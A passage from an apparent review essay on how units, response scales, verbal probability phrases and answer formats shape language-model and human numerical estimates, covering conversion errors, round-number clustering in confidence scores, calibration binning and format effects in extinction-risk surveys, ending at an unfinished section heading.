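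Asking in the local language did not help much. When asked in Korean for GDP in Korean won, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower than it did for dollars.

Written reasoning nearly solved the problem for the largest models. Without it, their average score for GDP was 72% lower in other currencies than in dollars. When the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning first, the score was as high as for dollars, although the longer answers cost much more to generate. Reasoning helped the smaller models less, and their score remained 44% lower than for dollars. Across all models, the calculation started from a dollar amount in 91% of the explanations.

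The score does not record the direction of an error. If a model remembers that rice costs 10 per kilogram and gives 10 as the price per pound, the answer is 2.2 times the correct price, and its error is capped at 100%. An answer five times the correct price gets the same score. Bui and colleagues therefore show that an unusual unit makes answers less accurate, but not whether it makes them systematically higher or lower.

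Conversion also depends on a factor that the model has memorized. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models new definitions of familiar units and constants. One prompt redefined a minute as 100 seconds and asked how many seconds there are in two minutes. A model that answers 120 has used the old definition. Larger models in the Llama and Mistral families did this more often than smaller ones, especially on questions that needed several steps. The problem was less severe for units than for constants such as pi. The paper calls this anchoring, although the old value comes from the model's memory rather than from a number in the prompt.

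Better knowledge may explain part of the increase with size, because a model cannot fall back on a usual value it has not memorized, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. On the hardest questions, with one constant swapped for another, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 53% of the ordinary versions correctly, compared with 73% for the model with 405 billion. The smaller model kept the memorized value in 20% of cases and the larger one in 53%. All these models are now old, and there is no practical need to define a minute as 100 seconds. But a workday has no fixed length, so a model told to assume 7.5 hours might still calculate with 8.

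### Conversion errors and unit effects

*NUMCoT* (2024) tested unit conversion directly, using four datasets modelled on the way people process numerals and units. The choice of unit can also affect a model's judgement, which is a different kind of failure from a conversion error. Suppose a model estimates that a job will take 40 hours, which is 5.3 workdays of 7.5 hours. If it answers "40 workdays" when asked for workdays, it has forgotten to convert, and if it answers "300 workdays", it has multiplied instead of dividing. An answer of "8 workdays" is harder to explain as a conversion error. The same model might correctly convert 40 hours to 5.3 workdays when asked to, and still estimate the job at 8 workdays when the prompt doesn't mention 40 hours.

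Conversion errors are often as large as the conversion factor. In Atta-Duncan's benchmark, for example, the total length of a carpenter's boards came out 100 times too large. These errors should mostly disappear if the model writes out the calculation or a program performs it. A unit effect can remain in either case, because the unit may have changed the model's estimate of the amount of work before any conversion.

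The studies by Sasaki, Bui and Stringli all used questions with a correct answer that the model could calculate or recall. Their results give good reason to check a model's conversions, but they don't show whether the unit changes an estimate when the model can't calculate or recall the answer.

### Direct tests on models

No published study seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to have a language model estimate an unknown quantity, such as the work in a software project, in hours in some sessions and in days in others.

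The nearest equivalent is *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which had three models choose between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user. The rooms, presented in 240 pairs, differed in price, view, floor and other features. From the models' choices, the researchers calculated the price increase that would offset each feature. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harbour view was worth HK$264 a night. The researchers then repeated the experiment with prices in US dollars, converted at US$0.13 per Hong Kong dollar.

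Rooms at HK$2,000 and HK$2,400 cost US$260 and US$312, so the numerical difference shrinks from 400 to 52. If a model responded to the bare numbers, as the human results on numerosity suggest it might, it would give price less weight in US dollars and seem willing to pay more for every feature. This did not happen consistently. GPT-4o put a higher value on access to the hotel club, but the values for the view became less extreme, and Reusens and colleagues describe the results as "rather robust" to the change of currency.

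However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Swapping the order of the two rooms, with prices still in Hong Kong dollars, changed GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama 3.3 70B's from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at HK$264 and HK$241. The prompt also stated all the prices, so the models had nothing to estimate.

The experiments on people can't fill this gap. A model may have learned the human pattern from its training data, where estimates in days probably accompany bigger jobs than estimates in hours do. But it might instead estimate every software task in hours and then convert, much as Bui and colleagues' models started from dollars, and then the unit would make no difference. We don't know even the direction of any effect, either for software tasks or for a model's estimates of its own running time in seconds or minutes.

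### The unit-ratio test

A test needs little more than repeated questions and a division. In an invented example, a model estimates a software task at 40 hours in one session and at 8 workdays in another, where the prompt defines a workday as 7.5 hours. The unit ratio is

(8 × 7.5) ÷ 40 = 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.

If the unit had no effect, the ratio would be 1, apart from chance variation. The unit index is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(7.5), or 0.20, similar to the software professionals' index on their larger task.

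Two answers are not enough to establish this, because the model might have given 60 hours if asked for hours again. If the logarithms of its answers have a standard deviation of 0.35 in both units, about two thirds of the answers in hours fall between 28 and 57, so an occasional 60 is to be expected. With n runs in each unit, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is 0.35 × √(2/n). The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, assuming the typical answers remain 40 hours and 8 workdays.

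| Runs in each unit | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.57 to 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.10 to 2.04 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.31 to 1.72 |

A single pair of estimates, one in each unit, is compatible with a large effect in either direction. After 50 runs in each unit, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference, because the ratio between the estimates would have moved towards 1 if the difference had been noise. Each run needs a fresh session, since a model that can see its earlier answer in hours may convert it to the other unit.

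Repetition removes the noise for only one task. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in almost all of Andrews and Sarkar's repeated runs. For such a model, even a ratio of 1.05 would look perfectly reliable, but it could still be peculiar to one task or phrase. The test therefore needs a ratio for each of many tasks, and a comparison between two paraphrases that both ask for hours. If the answers to those paraphrases also differ by a factor of 1.5, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the unit in particular.

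Rounding can also produce a spurious ratio. If a model's estimate is 40 hours but it answers in whole workdays of 7.5 hours, it must choose 5 or 6, which gives a ratio of 0.94 or 1.13. Allowing decimals or using longer tasks reduces the problem. The ratio only makes sense for units that differ by a constant factor, which excludes comparisons between Celsius and Fahrenheit or between percentages and odds.

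The length of the workday needs the most care. If the model uses five productive hours per developer per day instead of the defined length, 8 workdays are exactly 40 hours, and the ratio of 1.5 reflects a different conversion factor rather than a different estimate. Asking the model afterwards how many hours per day it used, as Jørgensen asked his project managers, would help detect this, though its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Comparing hours with minutes avoids the problem because an hour is always 60 minutes.

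If the ratio remains after these checks, two changes to the prompt could help to identify its cause. The first is to say that a coin toss decided the unit, so the unit gives no information about the size of the job. If the ratio then falls towards 1, the model had probably been using the unit as a hint. The second is to remind the model of the other unit by stating the conversion factor in both versions of the question. A similar reminder removed the effect in Briers and colleagues' experiments on consumers, so a fall in the ratio here would suggest that the model had been responding to the number without accounting for its unit.

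## Response scales: range, step size and round numbers

The response scale is part of the question because it determines what each number means. An "8" expresses strong confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 but very little on a scale from 0 to 100. The step size also limits the possible answers. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 5, a model can express 80% or 100% but not 90%. A scale can also hint at the expected answer, as when people assumed that the middle of a list of viewing times was typical.

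The response scale also determines which numerals a language model can choose from for its next token. Numerals such as 90 and 100 are much more common in text than 87 or 93, so a model may favour them regardless of its evidence. Answers on two scales should agree after conversion, just as answers in two units should, except for unavoidable rounding on a coarse scale.

### Round-number clustering

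Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 maths problems and 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, each set from a different dataset. Every prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. The table shows the results on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

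| Model | Commonest score | Share of answers with that score | Accuracy at that score | Share of the three commonest scores | Different scores used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
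| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the maximum confidence score on more than two thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible scores, and between 89% and 97% of all scores were multiples of five.

Three scores cover most of the answers, which is a more serious problem than rounding to the nearest five. If a model gives a score of 95 both when it recalls a fact clearly and when it is choosing between two plausible options, a user can't tell which answer to check. Rounding in itself is harmless, since it changes a score by at most two points, and people do it too.

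Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because they are frequent in training data. When two open-weight models wrote their scores, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability among the five likeliest tokens. The preference is therefore already present in the token probabilities, though this doesn't show whether it comes from training data. The preference persisted when the researchers sampled from GPT-5.2's full distribution instead of always choosing the likeliest token. Multiples of five then made up 88% of its scores on the general-knowledge questions, down from 94%.

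Token probabilities can recover some of the detail that clustering hides. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than only the number a model writes. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.4, and "90" and "80" 0.3 each. Its most likely answer is 95, but the weighted average is 89. If it gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "90" 0.1 on another question, the most likely answer is still 95, but the average is 94.5. This method requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

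### The step size

To find out whether another scale works better, Dai and Wang needed a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They used meta-d′, which psychologists developed for human confidence ratings. In their version, the researcher picks a threshold for high confidence and calculates

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of correct answers with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. If the two shares are equal, it is 0, and confidence says nothing about correctness.

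To allow for the difficulty of the questions, the efficiency ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, a similar measure of performance on the task itself. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information that went into the answers, and a lower ratio means some was lost. The table gives this ratio for five scales that start at 0, one with a raised lower bound and two with unusual ranges. Only the comparison of step sizes includes Llama 3 8B, an older model.

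| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
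| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | – | – | – |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale, with an advantage of 0.03 to 0.08 over the usual 0–100 scale, though the accuracy of the answers barely changed. GPT-5.2's advantage of 0.03 remained when the researchers sampled more randomly, gave the model the role of a forecaster or reversed the labels at the ends of the scale. For people, by contrast, Dai and Wang cite research that favours five to seven categories.

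Extra precision can't explain the improvement, because each step from 0 to 20 corresponds to five points out of 100, and models were already giving most of their answers in multiples of five. But the numerals change. An 85 becomes a 17 and a 95 becomes a 19, and neither is a round number, so a habitual preference for round numbers has less influence on the choice. On the general-knowledge questions, the share of GPT-5.2's scores that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%.

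Two features of the method make the size of the improvement uncertain. Dai and Wang convert confidence scores to a 0–1 scale and set the threshold for high confidence at 0.9 or 0.95. A score must exceed the threshold to count, so with the threshold at 0.9, a 9 out of 10 doesn't count as high confidence but a 19 out of 20 does. Part of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the threshold falls among the available answers. Their formula for d′ also uses the confidence scores, with a different threshold, so the ratio doesn't cleanly compare confidence with performance on the task.

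Some of the published figures also conflict. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The reported frequencies and accuracies imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the top score of 100 to about 72% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Even if its lower scores ranked every remaining correct answer above every remaining wrong one, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.62, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. The clustering is so strong that it probably doesn't depend on the exact figures, but the small advantage of the 0–20 scale needs independent replication.

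### Raised lower bounds and unusual ranges

To compare different ranges, Dai and Wang convert each score c to a scale from 0 to 1:

converted score = (c − l) ÷ (u − l),

where l is the lowest and u the highest possible score. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 90 becomes 90 ÷ 100, or 0.90. If the scale runs from 60 to 100, the same 90 becomes (90 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. To express the original level of confidence, the model would have to answer 96.

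| Scale | Meaning of a score of 90 | Score needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 20–100 | 0.875 | 92 |
| 40–100 | 0.83 | 94 |
| 60–100 | 0.75 | 96 |

Raising the lower bound to 20 made little difference, but on the scale from 60 to 100 the efficiency ratio fell for every model. The models' scores clustered near the top of that range, and the middle 90% covered only about one to three of the 40 available points.

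The prompt defined 60 as no confidence, so a model that still uses 90 to mean 90% is using the scale incorrectly. But the measure also makes the result worse. A score of 95 is above the 0.9 threshold on the usual scale, but on the 60–100 scale it converts to 0.875 and counts as low confidence. A model that kept answering 95 would move from high to low confidence even if it separated right answers from wrong ones just as well as before.

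The conversion also treats "no confidence" as a probability of 0. A respondent guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right, but could reasonably choose the lowest score to show that it is guessing. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct avoids this ambiguity.

Unusual ranges reduced the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of the scores were still multiples of five, although these make up only about a fifth of the available numbers. On the scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers were clearly outside the permitted range. Ending the scale at 97 instead of 100 slightly lowered the efficiency ratio in all six models. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that 100 is an especially strong attractor, but the threshold could again contribute, since a score of 90 is above the 0.9 threshold when the scale ends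 at 97 and exactly at it when the scale ends at 100.

### Small scales and calculated probabilities

A confidence score has no correct value for a single question, because the answer is either right or wrong. Jhang tested response scales on problems where the correct probability follows from the prompt. For example, suppose 10% of a group have a condition, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Someone with a positive test then has a 50% chance of having the condition. A model that answers 90% may have copied a number from the problem instead of calculating the result.

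An early trial with GPT-4o-mini suggested that anchoring might be weaker on a scale from 0 to 13, where the correct answer is 6.5 and 90 is not a valid answer. The difference between answers after high and low irrelevant anchors fell from 3.3 percentage points on the 0–100 scale to 0.9 on the 0–13 scale, but the trial had only four problems per condition.

A larger exploratory experiment compared scales ending at 7, 13, 15, 23 and 100, with decimals allowed. Qwen3-8B repeated a percentage from the problem in 44% of its answers on the 0–100 scale but in only 6% on the 0–7 scale, and its average error fell from 33 to 21 percentage points. Gemma 4 26B was more accurate on the 0–100 scale, with an average error of 6 points, compared with 11 to 16 on the others. On a second task, computing a weighted average of two groups, all five models were most accurate on the 0–100 scale. GPT-OSS-120B, the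 only model that reasoned before answering, had an average error below half a point on every scale.

Jhang then preregistered a test of scales ending at 13, 15 and 100 with four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B. When the problems contained percentages, 31% of responses on the 0–100 scale reproduced a number from the prompt, compared with between 1% and 2% on the 0–13 and 0–15 scales. But the average error was 6.8 percentage points higher on both of the shorter scales. When the problems used counts of people instead, the average error was 8.2 points higher on the 0–13 scale and 11.5 points higher on the 0–15 scale.

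Rounding can't account for this. Even if the models had answered only in whole numbers, rounding on the 0–13 scale would add less than two points on average. The models may instead have struggled to convert a percentage into thirteenths or fifteenths. Copying fell at least partly because a small scale rules out most of the numbers in the prompt. In the problems with counts, the smallest number was 22, so copying was impossible on both small scales. When Jhang converted all answers to percentages before looking for matches, the scale made no reliable difference.

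These results are compatible with the advantage of 0–20 because the two studies measure different things. Halving all of a model's confidence scores would leave them just as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they would be far from correct as probabilities. Jhang also didn't test 0–20, which is easier to convert to than 0–13 because each step is exactly five percentage points. The 0–20 scale is reasonable to try for deciding which answers to check. But Jhang's experiments don't support replacing percentages with a smaller scale when the number itself matters, as in a risk estimate.

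### Decimals and percentages

The choice between a 0–1 and a 0–100 scale may affect calibration. Radharapu and colleagues compared the two in four Llama models that judged other models' answers, with two prompts per model. The 0–100 scale gave better calibration in six of the eight comparisons, with an average miscalibration of 0.17 rather than 0.20. Both exceptions came from the same model, a 70-billion-parameter judge with additional training. The sample value in the prompt changed with the scale, from 0.3 to 30, so the scale may not be the only cause of the difference.

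The same change of scale hardly affected the results in Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which tested whether a model's written confidence or the token probability of its answer better predicts whether the answer is correct. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its written confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

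Which method ranked answers better depended on this text. When it was the question alone, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57, well below the 0.70 for written confidence. When it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, their AUROC rose to 0.76. Kim and Kang repeated the experiment with written confidence on a 0–100 scale instead of 0–1, and token probabilities again ranked answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

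The new format also led Llama 3 8B to omit the label "Probability:" so often that only 26% of its answers were usable. Changing the scale can therefore also change which answers enter the analysis, and those answers may not be typical.

Written confidence was also sensitive to details unrelated to the scale. For questions with several accepted spellings of the answer, models were 11 percentage points more confident in the standard form than in the first listed alternative. Confidence differed by only 6 points on average between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, a signal too weak for a finer scale to make up for.

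### Words instead of numbers

Another option is to have the model choose a phrase such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". This avoids round numbers, but the phrases have no fixed meaning. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven such phrases into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from older studies of people.

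The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people place this word near 0 and others near 50, so few give a number close to the human average.

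If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their numbers should add up to 100. The models' numbers added up to about 96 and people's to 85, so the models were more coherent on this test. But even if a model is coherent, readers will still underestimate the risk if it uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than they do. Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent from one run to the next, but didn't remove the upward shift.

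Petridis and colleagues also tested the conversion in both directions by giving each model a number, asking for a matching phrase, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 for both GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B. Always answering 50 would give an average error of only 25, so for the weakest models, converting to words and back lost nearly all the information.

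In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied phrase choice in a more realistic setting. They gave nine models 100 sampled estimates of a risk, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and had them choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently stronger phrases went with higher probabilities and is reduced if a model never used some of the phrases.

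GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and switched phrases at the same probabilities every time. Two Qwen3 models came next, at 0.78 and 0.70. Most of the others were small models that did much worse and left some phrases unused. Stating the underlying probability in the prompt didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the phrase, not in summarizing the estimates.

The models also had to describe how certain the risk estimate itself was. No model scored above 0.40 on this task, and the models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. Answers can therefore cluster on word scales too, though here they did so in the middle of the scale instead of near the top. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that some of this caution may be appropriate, since their score penalizes a model for avoiding extreme language about cancer or floods.

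Scores also changed when the list had five phrases instead of seven. GPT-5.4's score for likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.79, while a small DeepSeek-R1 model's rose from 0.18 to 0.39. The shorter list also used different phrases, so the number of phrases may not be the only reason.

It is unclear whether models choose phrases that are too strong or too weak. The models in Petridis and colleagues' study attached higher numbers to most phrases than people do, which suggests that models would choose weaker phrases than people for a given probability. But all nine models tested by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only 0.01 on average. The results may differ because the studies used different models and different reference values for the phrases. A model may also interpret a phrase differently from how it uses it, as the large errors in the two-way conversion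 suggest for the weaker models.

Defining each phrase in the prompt removes much of this ambiguity, because the model and the reader can at least refer to the same definition. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). But the steps are wide, so "No chance" would cover a 9% risk as well as a tiny one.

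### What clustering does to calibration scores

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It is the average difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. When most confidence scores fall on two or three values, the result can depend heavily on where the bin boundaries are.

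Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 48 right, and states 100% on another 50 and gets 47 right. If both groups fall into the top bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the calibration error is 0. With twenty bins, the groups are separate. The model is 6 points underconfident in the 90% group and 6 points overconfident in the 100% group, so the error is 0.06. The merged bin also hides that the model was slightly less accurate when it stated 100%.

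Even with ten bins, the result depends on which bin a score of exactly 90 goes into. Kim and Kang include the lower edge in each bin, which puts 90 together with 100. If the bins include their upper edge instead, 90 goes into the bin below and the error is again 0.06. This usually matters little because few scores fall exactly on an edge, but many do when scores cluster at round numbers.

Dai and Wang found similar effects in real data. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the general-knowledge questions was 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. It fell to 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. On the 0–20 scale, the two ways of forming ten bins gave much closer results, 0.054 and 0.048. Equally filled bins don't solve the problem, however, because about 41% of GPT-5.2's scores on these questions were 95. At least four of the ten bins would have to contain that score,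 and the answers that received it would be divided among them arbitrarily.

The choice of bins affects comparisons less than it affects error values. Kim and Kang calculated calibration error with between 5 and 50 bins. With every number of bins they used, the change of context reversed the ranking of written confidence and token probability in 8 out of 20 cases. Three methods without fixed bins changed the average difference between the two by at most 0.027. Dai and Wang's ranking of the 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100 scales also stayed the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins. Comparing error values from two papers that use different bins is therefore risky, but a comparison within one paper is less likely to depend on the bins.

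Radharapu and colleagues mainly rely on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, adds up the differences between correctness and confidence in that order, and takes the distance between the highest and lowest running total. In the example above, the answers with a score of 90 bring the total to (48 − 45) ÷ 100 = 0.03, and those with a score of 100 bring it back to 0. Without the extra weight that Radharapu and colleagues give to high confidence, the statistic is 0.03, so it detects the problem that the single bin hid. This calculation adds answers with identical scores as one block. If the software adds them one at a time, their arbitrary order can change the result.

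When a model uses only 15 to 28 different scores, the simplest approach is to list the accuracy and number of answers for each score. The list also shows when the scores are uninformative, which no measure of calibration can detect. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence score of 80 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

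## Percentages, odds and wording in questions about risk and the future

Percentages work well for the chance of rain, but they leave little room to express the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In surveys connected to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asking the question differently had a very large effect on the answers of members of the public. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

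### The extinction surveys

The institute also asked 912 college graduates outside the tournament for the same probabilities, and their percentages were close to the participants'. It then returned to the same sample with a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows the median answers for the period up to 2100.

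| Respondents and form of answer | Human extinction from any cause | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. On a scale of whole percentages, a person who believes that the chance is 1 in 15 million must choose between 0 and 1%. An answer of 1% would be 150,000 times too high, and even 0.01% would be 1,500 times too high. For a population of 8 billion, a 5% risk corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 15 million to about 530.

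Both the form of the answer and the list of examples changed between the surveys, so the results can't show which change lowered the estimates. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the list as a hint that their first answer had been too high.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One argued that people mostly see percentages between 1% and 99% but see odds used for lotteries and other rare events, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely picks a number that seems low in the question's format. A 0.1% chance sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although they are equal. Another reader expected the many examples of rare events to have the larger effect, and proposed an experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events expressed that way, with 0.0003% for lightning. Another would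 answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Very low answers from the first group would suggest that the examples were the cause, while very low answers from the second would suggest that the format was.

The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described a partial test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. So the examples influenced at least some people, although the odds format may also have had an effect. Karger notes that these respondents may be badly calibrated or may only want to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their number contains no more information than the words "very unlikely".

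Percentages can be just as hard to interpret. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

Older surveys had similar problems with their lists of answers. The essay *Public opinion about existential risk* describes one by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who considered extinction practically impossible therefore counted as giving it a 1% chance. Another researcher, Greenberg, used a list of eighteen options, six of them below 1%.

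Greenberg's results also show that a median can change by a factor of 100,000 without any change in the question. He put identically worded questions to two samples of over 200 people and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. This can happen when answers fall into two distant groups. If 101 of 201 people answer 1% or more and the other 100 answer 0.00001% or less, the median is at least 1%, but it drops to 0.00001% or less if one person moves to the lower group. The fall by a factor of 750,000 in the tournament's surveys therefore doesn't mean that the typical respondent's estimate fell by that much. Because the same people answered both times, the change in each person's answer would be a better measure.

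### Whether experts would be less affected

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. If the change of method lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

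The superforecasters were willing to give percentages below 1%. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. They might still have given different estimates if asked for odds. By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the "1 in X" survey with either group.

Experts' answers may also vary with the wording when the format stays the same. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. However, different researchers answered the two questions, and many answers lay close to the boundary between 5% and 10%,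 so chance may explain the difference.

Past forecasting records can't show which extinction estimate is closest to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Ordinary scoring also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 15 million gets almost exactly 0. Even with 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance, the probability that none will happen is 37%.

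Karger suggests comparing ways of asking on small probabilities that researchers can look up, such as the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. In a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early data from a few hundred people suggested that some produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger was not sure this would hold up. Until such results are available, we have no reason to assume that 1 in 15 million is more accurate than 5% just because people gave it after seeing examples.

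### Small probabilities in language models

The closest published test on models seems to be part of Jhang's study of several judgement biases. Jhang asked six model configurations to solve problems about a condition and an imperfect test for it, giving the data either as percentages or as counts out of 10,000 people. For example, 1% of people have the condition, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. In counts, 90 of the 100 people with the condition test positive, as do 990 of the 9,900 without it. The chance that someone with a positive result has the condition is therefore 90 ÷ 1,080, or 8.3%.

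People often neglect the 1% in the percentage version and do better with counts. The models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B, were almost always close to the correct answer with percentages, so switching to counts could improve their answers only slightly. These problems stated the figures plainly, unlike the stories that led Qwen3-8B to make such large errors on the 0–100 scale.

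Unlike in the extinction surveys, only the data in the problem changed format in this experiment, and the model always answered with a percentage. Another difference is that the smallest correct answer was 8.3%, which is not small for an extinction risk. In published tests, no one seems to have asked a model about the same rare event once as a percentage and once as "1 in X".

There is reason to expect the answer format to have a large effect. Nearly all the confidence scores that Dai and Wang collected were multiples of five. If a model also gave risks in multiples of five, its smallest non-zero answer would be 5%, which is 750,000 times 1 in 15 million. Verbal answers would not solve the problem, because the eleven expressions that Petridis and colleagues tested include nothing between "impossible" and "very unlikely". But a model may reproduce a published estimate of 5% and convert it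 correctly to 1 in 20. The format would then make no difference, though the estimate would still come from people who had answered in percentages.

A test on models could separate the format from the examples more easily than a survey can, because a model can answer every version in a fresh session without remembering the others. It would need four versions:

| Form of answer | No examples | Ten examples, including rare events |
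|---|---|---|
| Percentage, decimals allowed | version A | version B |
| "1 in X" | version C | version D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of the format, and comparing A with B would show the effect of the examples. The institute's surveys correspond roughly to A and D. A further version with common examples instead of rare ones would show whether the model chooses a value near the bottom of any list it is given.

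When a model gives its answers as "1 in X", the average depends on whether one averages the probabilities or the values of X. If a model answers 1 in 10 on one run and 1 in 1,000 on another, the average probability is 5.05%, but the average X is 505, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.2%. The results differ by a factor of about 25. Taking the median of an odd number of runs avoids this problem, as does averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

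### Success rates and advice

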